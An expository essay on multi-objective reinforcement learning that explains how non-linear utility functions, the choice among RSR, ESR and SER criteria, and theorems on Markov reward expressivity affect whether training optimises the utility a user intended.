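# Does reinforcement learning optimise the utility its user intended? Rewards with several objectives and non-linear utility functions

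## What it means to state a utility over several objectives

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical score for what happened, and adjusts its behaviour to earn higher scores later. Engineers have applied it to robots, lifts and power systems, and more recently to language models that have already learned to write. Users usually care about more than one thing. For example, they may want a car to be both quick and safe, or a treatment to be both effective and bearable. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, each aim has a separate score, and the user supplies a rule for trading them off. The learning method generally optimises that rule if it is a weighted sum of the scores, but for other rules, whether it does so depends on details that users often leave unstated.

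### Rewards, returns and utility functions

The learning program is called the agent. At each time step it is in some state, takes an action, and receives a reward, usually a single number. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one complete run, such as a game, a trip or a course of treatment. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually discounted so that a reward $k$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35 per cent of its value. Because most environments involve chance, one policy can produce many different returns, and the expected return is their average, weighted by probability. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives maximising this expected return as the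 agent's typical goal.

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* that discounting is already a statement about what the user finds useful, though few people treat it as one. In their example, an environment has small gold nuggets near the start and large ones far away. Which nuggets the agent goes for depends on their value and on the discount factor, which the designer chooses because nothing in the environment fixes it.

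With several objectives, the reward is a vector with one number per objective. The operator of a dam might track power generated, irrigation demand met and floods avoided. Returns and expected returns are then vectors too, and they don't always determine which policy is best. If one policy generates more power and another causes fewer floods, ranking them requires deciding how much power to give up to avoid a flood.

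A utility function $u$ says it. It takes a vector and gives back one number. The simplest kind is linear, a weighted sum

$$u(\mathbf{v}) = w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_d v_d,$$

and sometimes that is exactly right. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give the case of goods that the user buys and sells on an open market, where the prices are the weights. But plenty of wishes have another shape. A user may care about the worse of two outcomes (a minimum), or about clearing a bar on each objective (a threshold), or may value each extra unit less than the last (a square root). All of these are non-linear. (The reward hypothesis, to which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) gives a formal reading, holds that a single reward signal can express any goal at all.)

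### Three steps at which the wish can get lost

The intended utility is what the user wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. Three steps separate it from the behaviour of a trained system.

A user who states an intended utility as rewards and a utility function can get it wrong. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) describes this as a gap between the ideal specification and the design specification, terms it takes from Ortega and Maini. The standard illustration comes from *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). A designer, Alice, writes a reward for a robot without considering that it might meet lava, and the robot later drives through some. In the lava-free places Alice had in mind, a reward that ignored lava and a reward that penalised it would have produced the same behaviour, so she could not have found the omission by watching the robot there.

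*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) assumes that a person with enough time could in principle specify her own preferences, and attributes her uncertainty about the right specification to lack of time. Roijers and colleagues are less hopeful, and mention a train line that would spoil a beautiful view and a committee whose members want different things. More time might not help the committee much. Acceptable behaviour is also not good evidence of a well-stated utility. Hayes and colleagues compare two studies of a wet clutch, which has to engage both fast and smoothly. The earlier study combined both aims into a single reward and got acceptable results, but the later one tried several utility functions and found better policies.

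The effective objective, meaning the quantity that a method's updates actually increase, can differ from the stated utility. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows this in a simple setting, where a language model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The training method samples several answers to each question, gives each a weight, and makes the model more or less likely to produce an answer according to its weight. Designers typically justify their choice of weights as a way to reduce noise, but the weights also change the objective. If $p$ is the model's chance of getting a question right, the updates on average increase $h(p)$, averaged over the questions, where $h$ is an increasing function that depends on the weights. For REINFORCE, the oldest method, $h(p)$ is $p$. For training on the correct samples alone it is close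 to $\log p$, and for the popular algorithm GRPO it is close to the arcsine of $\sqrt{p}$.

Suppose one model answers two questions correctly with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and another has probability 0.5 on both. A user who wants the highest average success rate is indifferent between them, since both average 0.5. The average logarithm of these probabilities is about −1.20 for the first model and −0.69 for the second, so updates that maximise it favour the second. Davis and Recht give such differences little weight. With a single question, or with a model flexible enough to answer every question perfectly, all these objectives have the same optimum. The choice of $h$ matters when improving on one question makes the model worse on another, and Davis and Recht acknowledge that its practical effects are then hard to predict.

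Training can also fall short of the utility the user intended, even when the reward expresses it correctly. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that current algorithms are not guaranteed to find the best policy, so a correct reward may still fail to produce the right behaviour. Judging by behaviour alone, this failure can look the same as optimising a different utility from the one stated.

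Finally, what a trained system pursues can differ from its effective objective. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in a small grid world where collecting an apple earns +1 and colliding with a monster earns −1. The agent could also pick up shields, which earn no reward but destroy a monster on contact. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were around for nearly all of that time. Test episodes lasted 200 steps. The agent had often destroyed every monster by the later steps, but it kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples, even though the reward was correct throughout. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which had seen stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200. "Pursues" here describes behaviour, since Shah and colleagues do not require the system to contain a representation of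 any goal.

These losses need different fixes, and a rough way to tell them apart is to score the trained policy by the stated utility in the situations it trained on. If it does as well there as any policy could and the user is still unhappy, the stated utility was wrong. If some other policy would have scored clearly better, the training method is at fault. If the policy scores well in training but badly in new situations, and the stated utility still fits what the user wants there, the system has learned something other than the objective. The test depends on knowing what other policies could achieve, and users know little about that in large problems.

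### Where the utility function applies

A user who states a utility function $u$ must also say whether it applies to the reward vector at each step, the return vector at the end of each episode, or the expected return vector of the policy as a whole. These are the three standard choices, and $u$ accepts any of these vectors. Failing to specify one goes unnoticed when $u$ is a weighted sum. In what follows, $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the reward vector at step $t$ and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over episodes.

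Returns of scalarised rewards (RSR) applies $u$ at each step and adds up the results:

$$\text{RSR} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, u(\mathbf{r}_t)\Big].$$

Expected scalarised returns (ESR) applies $u$ to the whole return of each episode and then averages:

$$\text{ESR} = \mathbb{E}\Big[u\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbf{r}_t\Big)\Big].$$

Scalarised expected returns (SER) averages the returns first and applies $u$ last:

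$$\text{SER} = u\Big(\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbf{r}_t\Big]\Big).$$

RSR suits momentary hazards. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, give the example of a car collision. The risk of injury rises faster than the force of the impact, and many gentle bumps never do the harm of one violent crash. Since the harm depends on the force at a single step, $u$ should be applied at each step.

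ESR suits a single medical treatment because the patient goes through it once and lives with that outcome. A patient who is cured but has terrible side effects is not helped if the average patient has a partial cure and moderate side effects.

The daily commute is the usual example for SER. Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, describes a commuter who cares about average travel time over months or years and hardly about any one trip. But someone who wants only the lowest average travel time has a linear utility, for which SER and ESR agree, so this example doesn't distinguish them. Hayes and colleagues give a version that does. SER is right if the employer is flexible and asks only that the worker usually be on time, because early days make up for late ones. If the employer fines every late arrival, nothing makes up for a late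 day, so ESR is right.

*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) recommends ESR for a policy that runs once, and SER for one that runs many times if the average over the runs determines the utility. A hospital may apply one treatment policy to thousands of patients without meeting that condition, because each patient gets a single episode and one patient's good outcome does nothing for the next. Roijers and colleagues make the same point when they ask whether the return accumulates for one user or goes to a different user each time.

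The answer also depends on what the designer calls an episode. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) describes a power plant under pollution rules, and says that a cap on the year's emissions calls for SER and a fine for every day over the limit calls for ESR. This works if an episode is a day. If an episode is instead a year and each step is a day, the same yearly cap calls for ESR and the same daily fine calls for RSR. Even with one-day episodes, a year's emissions are a sum over 365 actual days, which will be close to 365 times the expected daily value but need not equal it.

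### One utility function, three best policies

Suppose two villages share a water supply. An episode lasts two days, there is no discounting, and the reward vector $(x, y)$ lists the units of water that reach each village on a given day. The user cares about the village that does worse, so $u(x, y) = \min(x, y)$. Three policies are available. Policy A sends 2 units to each village on both days. Policy B picks one village by a coin flip at the start of the episode and sends it 7 units a day, while the other gets nothing. Policy C sends 6 units to the first village on day one and 6 to the second on day two.

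| Policy | Reward vectors | RSR | ESR | SER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2,2), then (2,2) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | (7,0) twice or (0,7) twice, by coin flip | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| C | (6,0), then (0,6) | 0 | 6 | 6 |

On each day under policy C, one village gets nothing, so the daily minimum is 0 and RSR gives $0 + 0 = 0$. Both villages receive 6 over the episode, so ESR gives $\min(6, 6) = 6$, and SER also gives 6 because every episode is alike. Policy B always ends with a return of $(14, 0)$ or $(0, 14)$. The minimum of each is 0, so ESR gives 0, but the average of the two returns is $(7, 7)$, so SER gives 7.

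So A is best under RSR, C under ESR and B under SER. The utility function is the same in every column, but the columns differ in how much unevenness can cancel out. None can under RSR, unevenness within an episode can under ESR, and unevenness between episodes can as well under SER. When the utility function is the minimum, RSR never exceeds ESR, and ESR never exceeds SER, for any policy. Which column is right depends on the villages. If people must drink the water on the day it arrives, the user wants A. If only the two-day total matters, C is better. If the scheme runs for years and both villages have enough storage to last through a long run of bad luck, B delivers the most.

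How much a mix-up harms the user depends on which criterion replaces the one she meant. If she meant ESR and gets the best policy under RSR, she ends up with A, which is worth 4 to her instead of 6. If she gets the best policy under SER, she ends up with B, which leaves one village without water in every episode.

With the linear utility $x + y$ in place of the minimum, all three criteria give 8 for A, 14 for B and 12 for C, so B always ranks first. A weighted sum of totals equals the total of the weighted sums, and the same is true of averages, so it makes no difference when $u$ is applied. A user with a linear utility therefore doesn't need to specify which criterion to use, but the agreement between the criteria does not make B a good policy for people who are thirsty.

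SER and ESR can also disagree under utilities other than the minimum. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues compare two lotteries under $u = x_1^2 + x_2^2$, which, unlike the minimum, gives higher utility to extreme outcomes. The first lottery gives $(4,3)$ or $(2,3)$ with equal probability. The second gives $(1,3)$ with probability 0.9 and $(10,2)$ with probability 0.1. The first, less variable lottery scores higher under SER (18 against 12.02), while the second, more variable one scores higher under ESR (19.4 against 19).

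A non-linear utility is therefore incomplete until the user says where it applies. Some users will need to name more than one place, as in the toxic-exposure problem of Mertens and colleagues, where a single day's dose, a month's total and the long-run average can each do harm. If the user doesn't say, the choice follows convention, which differs between multi-objective and single-objective learning. Most multi-objective work has assumed SER. Roijers and colleagues knew of no multi-objective work that used ESR, and Rodriguez-Soto still calls it understudied in 2026. Ordinary single-objective learning adds up one number per step, which amounts to RSR. A user who computes $\min(x, y)$ at every step and passes the result to a standard algorithm has therefore asked for policy A, even if she didn't know there was a choice.

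## Theorems on what a single reward signal can express

A user who computes the minimum at every step but cares about the whole episode might try to fix the mistake by choosing a different reward. She can assign any number to each action in each state, and some choice of numbers might lead an ordinary single-objective algorithm to the policy she intended. The reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton proposed in 2004, implies that such numbers exist for every goal. It holds that pursuing any goal can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives at each step.

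Theorists have since worked out which goals fit this description. Most of their results concern Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step (for example, the current state and action). Standard algorithms are designed for rewards of this kind.

### Five conditions for the reward hypothesis

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues treat a goal as a ranking of histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. Chance usually affects which history a policy produces, so the ranking has to cover lotteries over histories as well. Four of their conditions come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

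- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the user prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C, whatever the bias of the coin.
- Continuity: if she ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.

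A ranking that meets these four conditions has a utility function over histories whose average reproduces it, and this already gives a reward. At each step the agent earns however much that step raised the utility of its history so far. The trouble is that computing this reward can take a complete memory of the history. A fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, makes the memory unnecessary. Take any two lotteries and put the same step $t$ in front of both. The strength of the user's preference between them must become $\gamma(t)$ times what it was, where $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the step. Bowling and colleagues prove that a ranking meets all five conditions exactly when some Markov reward $r$ satisfies

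$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the history that begins with $t$ and continues with $h$.

So the hypothesis is true of some goals and false of others, including goals that constrain an average. Suppose a delivery firm wants the highest average profit it can get without letting its average safety margin fall below zero. Plan A has a profit of 2 and a margin of 0, plan B a profit of 4 and a margin of −1, and plan C a profit of 0 and a margin of 1. The firm prefers A to B because B breaks the constraint. But a coin flip between A and C averages a profit of 1 and a margin of 0.5, while a coin flip between B and C averages a profit of 2 and a margin of 0. Both gambles meet the constraint, so the firm prefers the one with B, which earns more, and this violates independence. The firm's preferences also violate continuity, which requires some gamble between A and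 B to be exactly as good as any plan ranked between them. Plan D, with a profit of 1 and a margin of 0, ranks between them, but any chance of B breaks the constraint, so no gamble is exactly as good as D.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) define tasks by the behaviour a designer wants. A task can be a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). For each kind of task, they find an example in some environment that no Markov reward can express.

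In one example with two states and two actions, the designer accepts only the two policies that take a different action in each state. A single reward signal cannot make only these policies optimal, because the agent earns its reward in each state separately. If both are optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so the two policies that repeat the same action are optimal too. For the same reason, a single reward signal cannot express "always move in the same direction" on a grid when any of the four directions is acceptable.

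In another of their examples, the acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state that the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues don't count this as a goal, because both policies produce identical histories. But they accept the example with two actions as a real failure and trace it to their fifth condition.

To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. They used a linear program to find a suitable reward for each set or show that none existed. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Few users want a random set of policies, though, so these shares are weak evidence about the tasks people actually have. More important in practice, they also showed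 that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so a designer may need to know in advance where the agent will act.

### One reward in place of several

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask the question for several objectives. They consider any rule that ranks policies by their expected return vectors. This covers every SER utility, along with some rankings that no utility function represents and some that have no best policy. They then ask when a single Markov reward, in the same environment and with the same discount factor, puts all the policies in the same order. Their Theorem 1 is that if any reward does so, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does so as well:

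$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i R_i(s,a).$$

No other formula for a single reward will therefore work for a user who has ruled out weighted sums. In the proof, a policy's expected return under any Markov reward is a sum over state-action pairs, with each pair's reward multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy is expected to visit it. Expected return is thus a linear function of these visit counts. The user's ranking depends only on the $k$ expected returns, so two policies with the same $k$ returns must also have the same expected return under the single reward. Skalse and Abate show that the policies cover enough of the space of visit counts to complete the proof with linear algebra, because a linear function that cannot change while $k$ others stay fixed is a weighted sum of those $k$.

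John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem about groups of people in 1955. Suppose a group judges lotteries by the expected value of its own utility function, and that whenever two lotteries give every member the same expected utility, they also give the group the same expected utility. Then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In Skalse and Abate's version, objectives replace members, trajectories replace outcomes, and the return of the single reward replaces the group's utility. Their theorem needs its own proof because Harsanyi assumed finitely many outcomes and considered every lottery over them, whereas an environment can have infinitely many trajectories and its policies produce only some of the possible lotteries.

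Harsanyi's premises also help explain how SER and ESR depart from a weighted sum. Non-linear SER satisfies the premise about equal expected utilities but isn't the expected utility of what happens in an episode. Non-linear ESR is such an expected utility, but it can rank policies differently when their expected returns are equal. In the village example, policy B's coin flip gives each village 7 units on average but is worth 0 under ESR, whereas guaranteeing each village 7 units would be worth 7. Theorem 1 covers only rankings that depend on expected returns, so ESR needs a separate argument.

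Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to four common kinds of goal. A single reward can express these goals only when they are trivial.

| Goal | How it ranks policies | When a single reward suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | By the first objective, with the second used only to break ties, and so on | All objectives that distinguish policies rank them the same way or in exact reverse |
| Max-min | By the lowest of the expected returns | One objective is never above any other, whatever the policy |
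| Thresholds | By how many objectives reach their thresholds | No threshold separates any policy from another |
| Constraint | By the first objective until it reaches a threshold, then by the second | The objectives rank policies alike, no policy exceeds the threshold, or every policy meets it |

In the lexicographic case, a very large weight on the first objective is enough if the user considers only finitely many policies and knows the smallest gap between them. But policies can randomise, so two of them can differ on the first objective by an arbitrarily small amount. For any fixed weight, the second objective can then wrongly decide the ranking of some pair.

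### What weights miss

Suppose an agent makes one choice per episode, among three actions with returns of (10,0), (4,4) and (0,10), and the user's utility is the minimum. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the three actions score $10w_1$, $4(w_1+w_2)$ and $10w_2$. The larger weight is at least half the total, so one of the extreme actions always scores at least $5(w_1+w_2)$, and (4,4) never wins. (Two negative weights would select it, but only by penalising the agent for delivering more of everything.)

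Under ESR, (4,4) is the best choice because it is worth 4 and the others are worth 0. A coin flip between the two extremes is also worth 0, because every episode gives zero reward on one objective. Under SER, the same coin flip averages (5,5), so it is worth 5, more than (4,4).

Rewards of 0, 4 and 0 for the three actions express the ESR ranking here, even though they aren't a weighted sum of the original rewards. A single reward is enough because each episode has only one step, which makes ESR and RSR the same. No single reward can express the SER ranking. The user is indifferent between the two extreme actions, so both must earn the same reward. A coin flip between them then earns that same reward on average and can't rank above them, although the user values it at 5 and each extreme at 0.

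### Does the whole ranking have to match?

Skalse and Abate argue that a reward must rank imperfect policies correctly, because in complex environments it is often impossible to find the best policy and training ends with an imperfect one. They also show that if the reward only had to make the desired policy the best one, the requirement would be almost trivial to meet. For any policy that chooses one definite action in each state, a reward of 0 for those actions and −1 for all others makes it the only best policy. However, the user must already know the policy to write that reward, so she would not need learning to find it.

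This is a good reason to require more of a reward than the right best policy, but it doesn't justify requiring the reward to rank every policy correctly. A reward that swaps the worst policy with the second worst does no harm if training produces a policy anywhere near the top of the ranking. Theorem 1 alone doesn't distinguish harmless mismatches like this from disastrous ones. The user needs to know how much utility she could lose by training on an approximate reward, which Skalse and Abate leave as an open question.

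In the three-action example with equal weights, the coin flip and the two extreme actions tie for first place. An algorithm that maximises the weighted sum may therefore settle on (10,0), which is worth nothing to a user who wants the lower of the two objectives to be as high as possible. A different Markov reward would not fix this, because no Markov reward makes a randomised policy the only best one. Skalse and Abate give the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. So for SER goals whose best policy is randomised, part of the problem remains even if we care only about the best policy.

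### Risk aversion

Users can run into similar trouble with one objective. Skalse and Abate describe someone who prefers a guaranteed reward of 5 to a coin flip between 11 and nothing, although the flip averages 5.5. Economists model such caution with a concave utility function, in which each extra unit of reward adds less utility than the one before. Applying this function to the total reward at the end of the episode gives ESR with a single objective.

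Let the utility be the square root of the total. An agent that has collected nothing should take the certain 5, since $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ and the coin flip averages $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{11} \approx 1.66$. An agent that has already collected 100 should gamble, because $\sqrt{105} \approx 10.247$ while $\tfrac{1}{2}(\sqrt{100} + \sqrt{111}) \approx 10.268$. The right choice depends on the accrued reward, but a Markov reward is the same in both situations if the state doesn't record that total.

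Skalse and Abate generalise this in Theorem 2. If two Markov rewards have returns $G_1$ and $G_2$ that rank every conceivable trajectory in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then $G_1 = b\,G_2 + a$ for constants $a$ and $b$, with $b$ positive. The second reward's return therefore can't be the square root or logarithm of the first's, because neither function is linear. Skalse and Abate don't know whether the theorem needs the condition on the discount factor, but designers almost always choose a value above 0.5.

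"Every conceivable trajectory" is a strong condition, because many trajectories are impossible in most environments. Skalse and Abate note that in a tree-shaped environment, where paths branch and never rejoin, a new reward can be chosen so that its return equals any function of the original return. They set this case aside because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment, and the new reward would not carry over to a different environment.

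### Adding accrued reward to the state

The tree is an exception because each state there reveals the path that led to it. A designer can get much the same effect elsewhere by adding the accrued reward to the state. Call the accrued reward vector before step $t$ $\mathbf{z}_t$, and leave out discounting for now. The agent then receives

$$R_t = u(\mathbf{z}_t + \mathbf{r}_t) - u(\mathbf{z}_t).$$

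When the rewards are added up over an episode, all the terms cancel except the utility of the final total minus the utility of zero. The expected sum is therefore ESR, apart from a constant. This reward is the history-based reward of Bowling and colleagues, with a running total in place of the full history.

Policy C in the village example sent 6 units to one village on the first day and 6 to the other on the second. After day one the totals are (6,0) and their minimum is still 0, so the reward is 0. After day two the totals are (6,6) and the minimum rises to 6, so the reward is 6. The rewards sum to 6, which matches the value under ESR, whereas rewarding each day's minimum gave 0. With discounting, the state must also include the time step, and the designer must scale each reward up to offset the discount.

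For RSR the designer needs none of this, because $u(\mathbf{r}_t)$ is already a Markov reward. For SER, recording more in the state doesn't help. The value of a policy under any single reward is an average over episodes, so a coin flip between two equally good policies has the same value as either, but the user in the three-action example doesn't value them equally. She can get around this by joining many episodes into one long one and carrying the totals across. Over enough repetitions, the average return will usually settle close to the expected return. But this replaces SER with ESR over a longer period, and the agent has to keep track of everything that happened in that period.

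Bowling and colleagues give an example of risk aversion in which enlarging the state helps. An agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses between 0 and 1, and its user penalises variance in the total. If the penalty is large enough, the agent should choose whichever number it didn't receive, so that the total is always 1. It can do that only if the state includes the first reward. A suitable reward function then makes this policy the best. But no single reward function ranks all the policies as this user does, because variance, like SER, depends on an average over episodes.

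Even where adding accrued reward to the state works, it can make the problem much larger. Suppose two objectives each give a whole number from 0 to 10 at each of 100 steps. Each total can take 1,001 values, so the enlarged problem may have about a million times as many states as the original. Accrued reward is still a short summary of the history. Abel and colleagues doubt that agents could reasonably learn from rewards that depend on the full history, since the number of possible histories grows so quickly with length. Although the agent receives a single number, the designer has to fix the utility function in advance, because changing it changes the rewards, and someone still has to measure every objective separately to keep the totals.

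### Seventeen ways to state an objective

Subramani, Williams and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, include these results in a broader comparison of 17 formalisms for stating an objective, from ordinary Markov rewards to formulas in temporal logic. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce all the rankings of policies that the other can. They call ESR "inner" multi-objective learning and SER "outer", according to whether the utility function is inside or outside the average.

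Inner multi-objective learning is exactly as expressive as assigning an arbitrary number to each whole trajectory. ESR is equally expressive, even with a single reward. The designer picks a reward and a discount factor that give every trajectory a different return, and the utility function then maps each return to the number for that trajectory. A user would not write down such a lookup table as a utility function, and Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that the result relies on allowing arbitrary functions.

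Outer learning can express some rankings that cannot be expressed by assigning a number to each trajectory. For example, a user may want a trajectory to occur with a probability of at least one half, but not care how far the probability exceeds that. If the trajectory's number is high enough to make it worth pursuing, a higher probability is always better. Accrued reward cannot express SER for the same reason.

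With one reward for each combination of state, action and next state, outer learning can also express everything that inner learning can. That comes to 400 rewards in an environment with ten states and four actions. The result also assumes policies that depend only on the current state, because for those policies expected visit counts determine the whole distribution of trajectories. If policies have memory, an agent that flips a coin once and repeats the chosen action can have the same expected visit counts as one that flips a coin at every step, but a different distribution of trajectories.

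The formalisms can't all be ranked from least to most expressive. Outer learning with one reward, temporal logic and reward machines (which track the past with a finite set of internal states) can each express rankings that the other two cannot. Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise the most expressive formalisms in general, but didn't study this.

### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

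*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) hypothesises that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) objects to the assumption that this reward is a single number. Vamplew and colleagues quote Silver and colleagues' claim that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time, and risk-averse or risk-seeking utilities.

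The claim about weighted combinations is correct. The claim about risk is correct for ESR if the state includes the accrued reward, but otherwise Theorem 2 is an obstacle. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted sums miss some of the best trade-offs, those in a concave part of the Pareto front. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes that can't be improved on one objective without worsening another. In the three-action example, (4,4) is on a concave part of it. But this holds only if the user rules out coin flips or, as under ESR, gets nothing from them. Under SER, the coin flip's (5,5) is better on both objectives, so (4,4) is not on the front.

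The two sides also disagree about which problem is the general one. Silver and colleagues regard multi-objective and risk-sensitive learning as special cases, and expect a solution to the general problem of maximising cumulative reward to cover them. Vamplew and colleagues regard the single reward as the special case, because it is a vector of length one and turning a longer vector into one number loses information. They are right mathematically, and SER goals show that the loss can matter. Even so, many tasks with a linear or RSR utility don't need a vector.

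Their argument from flexibility does not rely on a theorem. If a self-driving car learns from one number that combines travel time, comfort, safety and fuel use, it has to learn again from a new reward when fuel becomes much more expensive. An agent that had received the four rewards separately could have learned policies for several weightings in advance, and could switch at once. This advantage exists even if the user's utility is always a weighted sum, so it concerns learning rather than what a reward can express.

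The hypothesis of Silver and colleagues is about the abilities an agent would develop by maximising reward, so none of these theorems refutes it. Vamplew and colleagues agree that a single reward can account for some abilities, such as acquiring knowledge and imitating others, but doubt that it can account for social intelligence or the full complexity of human language. An agent could become very capable by maximising a reward that does not match what its user wants. Vamplew and colleagues think such an agent poses an unacceptable risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour, even if a single reward is enough to produce general intelligence.

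## Theorems on utility functions that have no best policy

If no single reward can express a user's utility, the user may keep the rewards separate and use a learning method to maximise the utility function directly. This makes sense only if some policy has the highest utility. In ordinary reinforcement learning, one always does. Roijers and colleagues cite the standard theorem that a problem with a single reward has a best policy that takes one fixed action in each state, so it needs no memory or randomness. With several rewards and a non-linear utility function, there may be no best policy, in which case no learning method can maximise the utility.

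Rodriguez-Soto studies which utility functions have no best policy. Many multi-objective methods compute a set of candidate policies without knowing the user's utility function, then let the user choose among them. These methods assume that some policy maximises the user's utility function, whatever it is.

### A maximum that no policy reaches

Rodriguez-Soto's Theorem 3 concerns SER and uses a very small task. The agent acts once, choosing between an action with reward (1,0) and an action with reward (0,1). The utility function is

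$$u(x, y) = \frac{x}{2} + y + b(x),$$

where the bonus $b(x)$ is 1 if $x$ is above 0, and 0 otherwise. A user with this utility cares more about the second objective but doesn't want the agent to neglect the first completely.

If the agent takes the first action with probability $p$, its expected return is $(p, 1-p)$. For any $p$ above 0, the utility is

$$\frac{p}{2} + (1 - p) + 1 = 2 - \frac{p}{2}.$$

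Lowering $p$ therefore always raises the utility, as long as $p$ stays above 0. The utility is 1.95 at $p = 0.1$ and 1.995 at $p = 0.01$. At $p = 0$ the bonus disappears and the utility drops to 1. Policies can get as close to 2 as the user likes, but no policy reaches it, so there is no best policy.

This utility function is strictly increasing, so more of either objective is always better. Researchers often assume little else about a user, but the example shows that this assumption doesn't guarantee a best policy. *An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez, 2024) gave an earlier example, which uses the same task but sets the utility to $1/|x-y|$, or to 0 when $x = y$. This utility is 50 at $p = 0.49$, 500 at $p = 0.499$ and 0 at $p = 0.5$. Unlike the utility in the newer example, it can fall when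 one objective increases, so few users would have it.

Even though no policy is optimal, the user loses very little utility, since at $p = 0.01$ she is within 0.005 of the limit. She can also create an optimum by setting a minimum for the first objective. If the bonus requires $x$ to be at least 0.01, the best policy is $p = 0.01$. Fixing the number of episodes also creates an optimum. Over 100 episodes, the agent does best by taking the first action exactly once, which gives an average return of (0.01, 0.99) and a utility of 1.995.

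The greater danger is that the best policies are very close to the worst one. If an engineer trains a policy with $p = 0.01$ and then deploys only its most likely action, the utility falls from 1.995 to 1. Testing may not tell these two policies apart, because an agent with $p = 0.01$ has a 37 per cent chance of never taking the first action in 100 episodes.

Under ESR, the same utility function has a best policy in this task. The first action is worth 1.5 and the second is worth 1, so the agent should always take the first.

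### Putting off a required action

Theorem 9 gives an example for ESR with an episode that never ends. The agent stays in one state and repeatedly chooses between an action with reward (1,0) and one with reward (0,1000), with a discount factor of 0.1. The utility is $x + y$ if both totals are above 0, and $-1/(x+y)$ otherwise. The agent therefore has to take the first action at least once, but each time it does, it gives up the much larger reward from the second.

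| When the agent takes the first action | Return | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 only | (1, 111.1) | 112.1 |
| Step 2 only | (0.1, 1011.1) | 1011.2 |
| Step 3 only | (0.01, 1101.1) | 1101.1 |
| Never | (0, 1111.1) | −0.0009 |

Each delay raises the utility, which approaches 1111.1 without reaching it. An agent that delays the action whenever doing so raises the utility will never act, and will end up with almost nothing. But each delay adds only a tenth of the previous gain, so an agent that acts at step 3 is within 1 per cent of the limit.

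Rodriguez-Soto remarks in the proof that every memoryless policy has negative utility here. This is true if the policy always takes the same action, but false if it chooses at random. An agent that takes the first action with probability $p$ at every step will almost certainly take both actions eventually, and its average utility is $(1000 - 999p)/0.9$. At $p = 0.001$ that is about 1110. The theorem still holds, because lowering $p$ always raises the average utility as long as $p$ stays above 0.

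A deadline would remove the problem, since the best plan would be to take the first action at the last step. Under ESR, a deadline guarantees a best policy for every utility function, provided there are finitely many states, actions and possible rewards. An episode of fixed length can then unfold in only finitely many ways, and the utility function assigns each a number. An agent with full memory can work backwards from the end and choose the best action at every point. A deadline doesn't help under SER, as Theorem 3 shows with an episode of one step.

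### What continuity guarantees

Both examples depend on a jump in the utility function. Under SER, a continuous utility function always has a best policy from any given starting state (Rodriguez-Soto's Theorem 5). The expected returns that policies can achieve form a closed and bounded region, whose corners belong to policies that take a fixed action in each state, and a continuous function on such a region reaches its maximum. The theorem covers the minimum and the square root, which are both continuous. A best policy can exist without continuity, however. A bonus for reaching at least 0.01 also creates a jump, but the policy that reaches exactly 0.01 earns the bonus, so a best policy exists.

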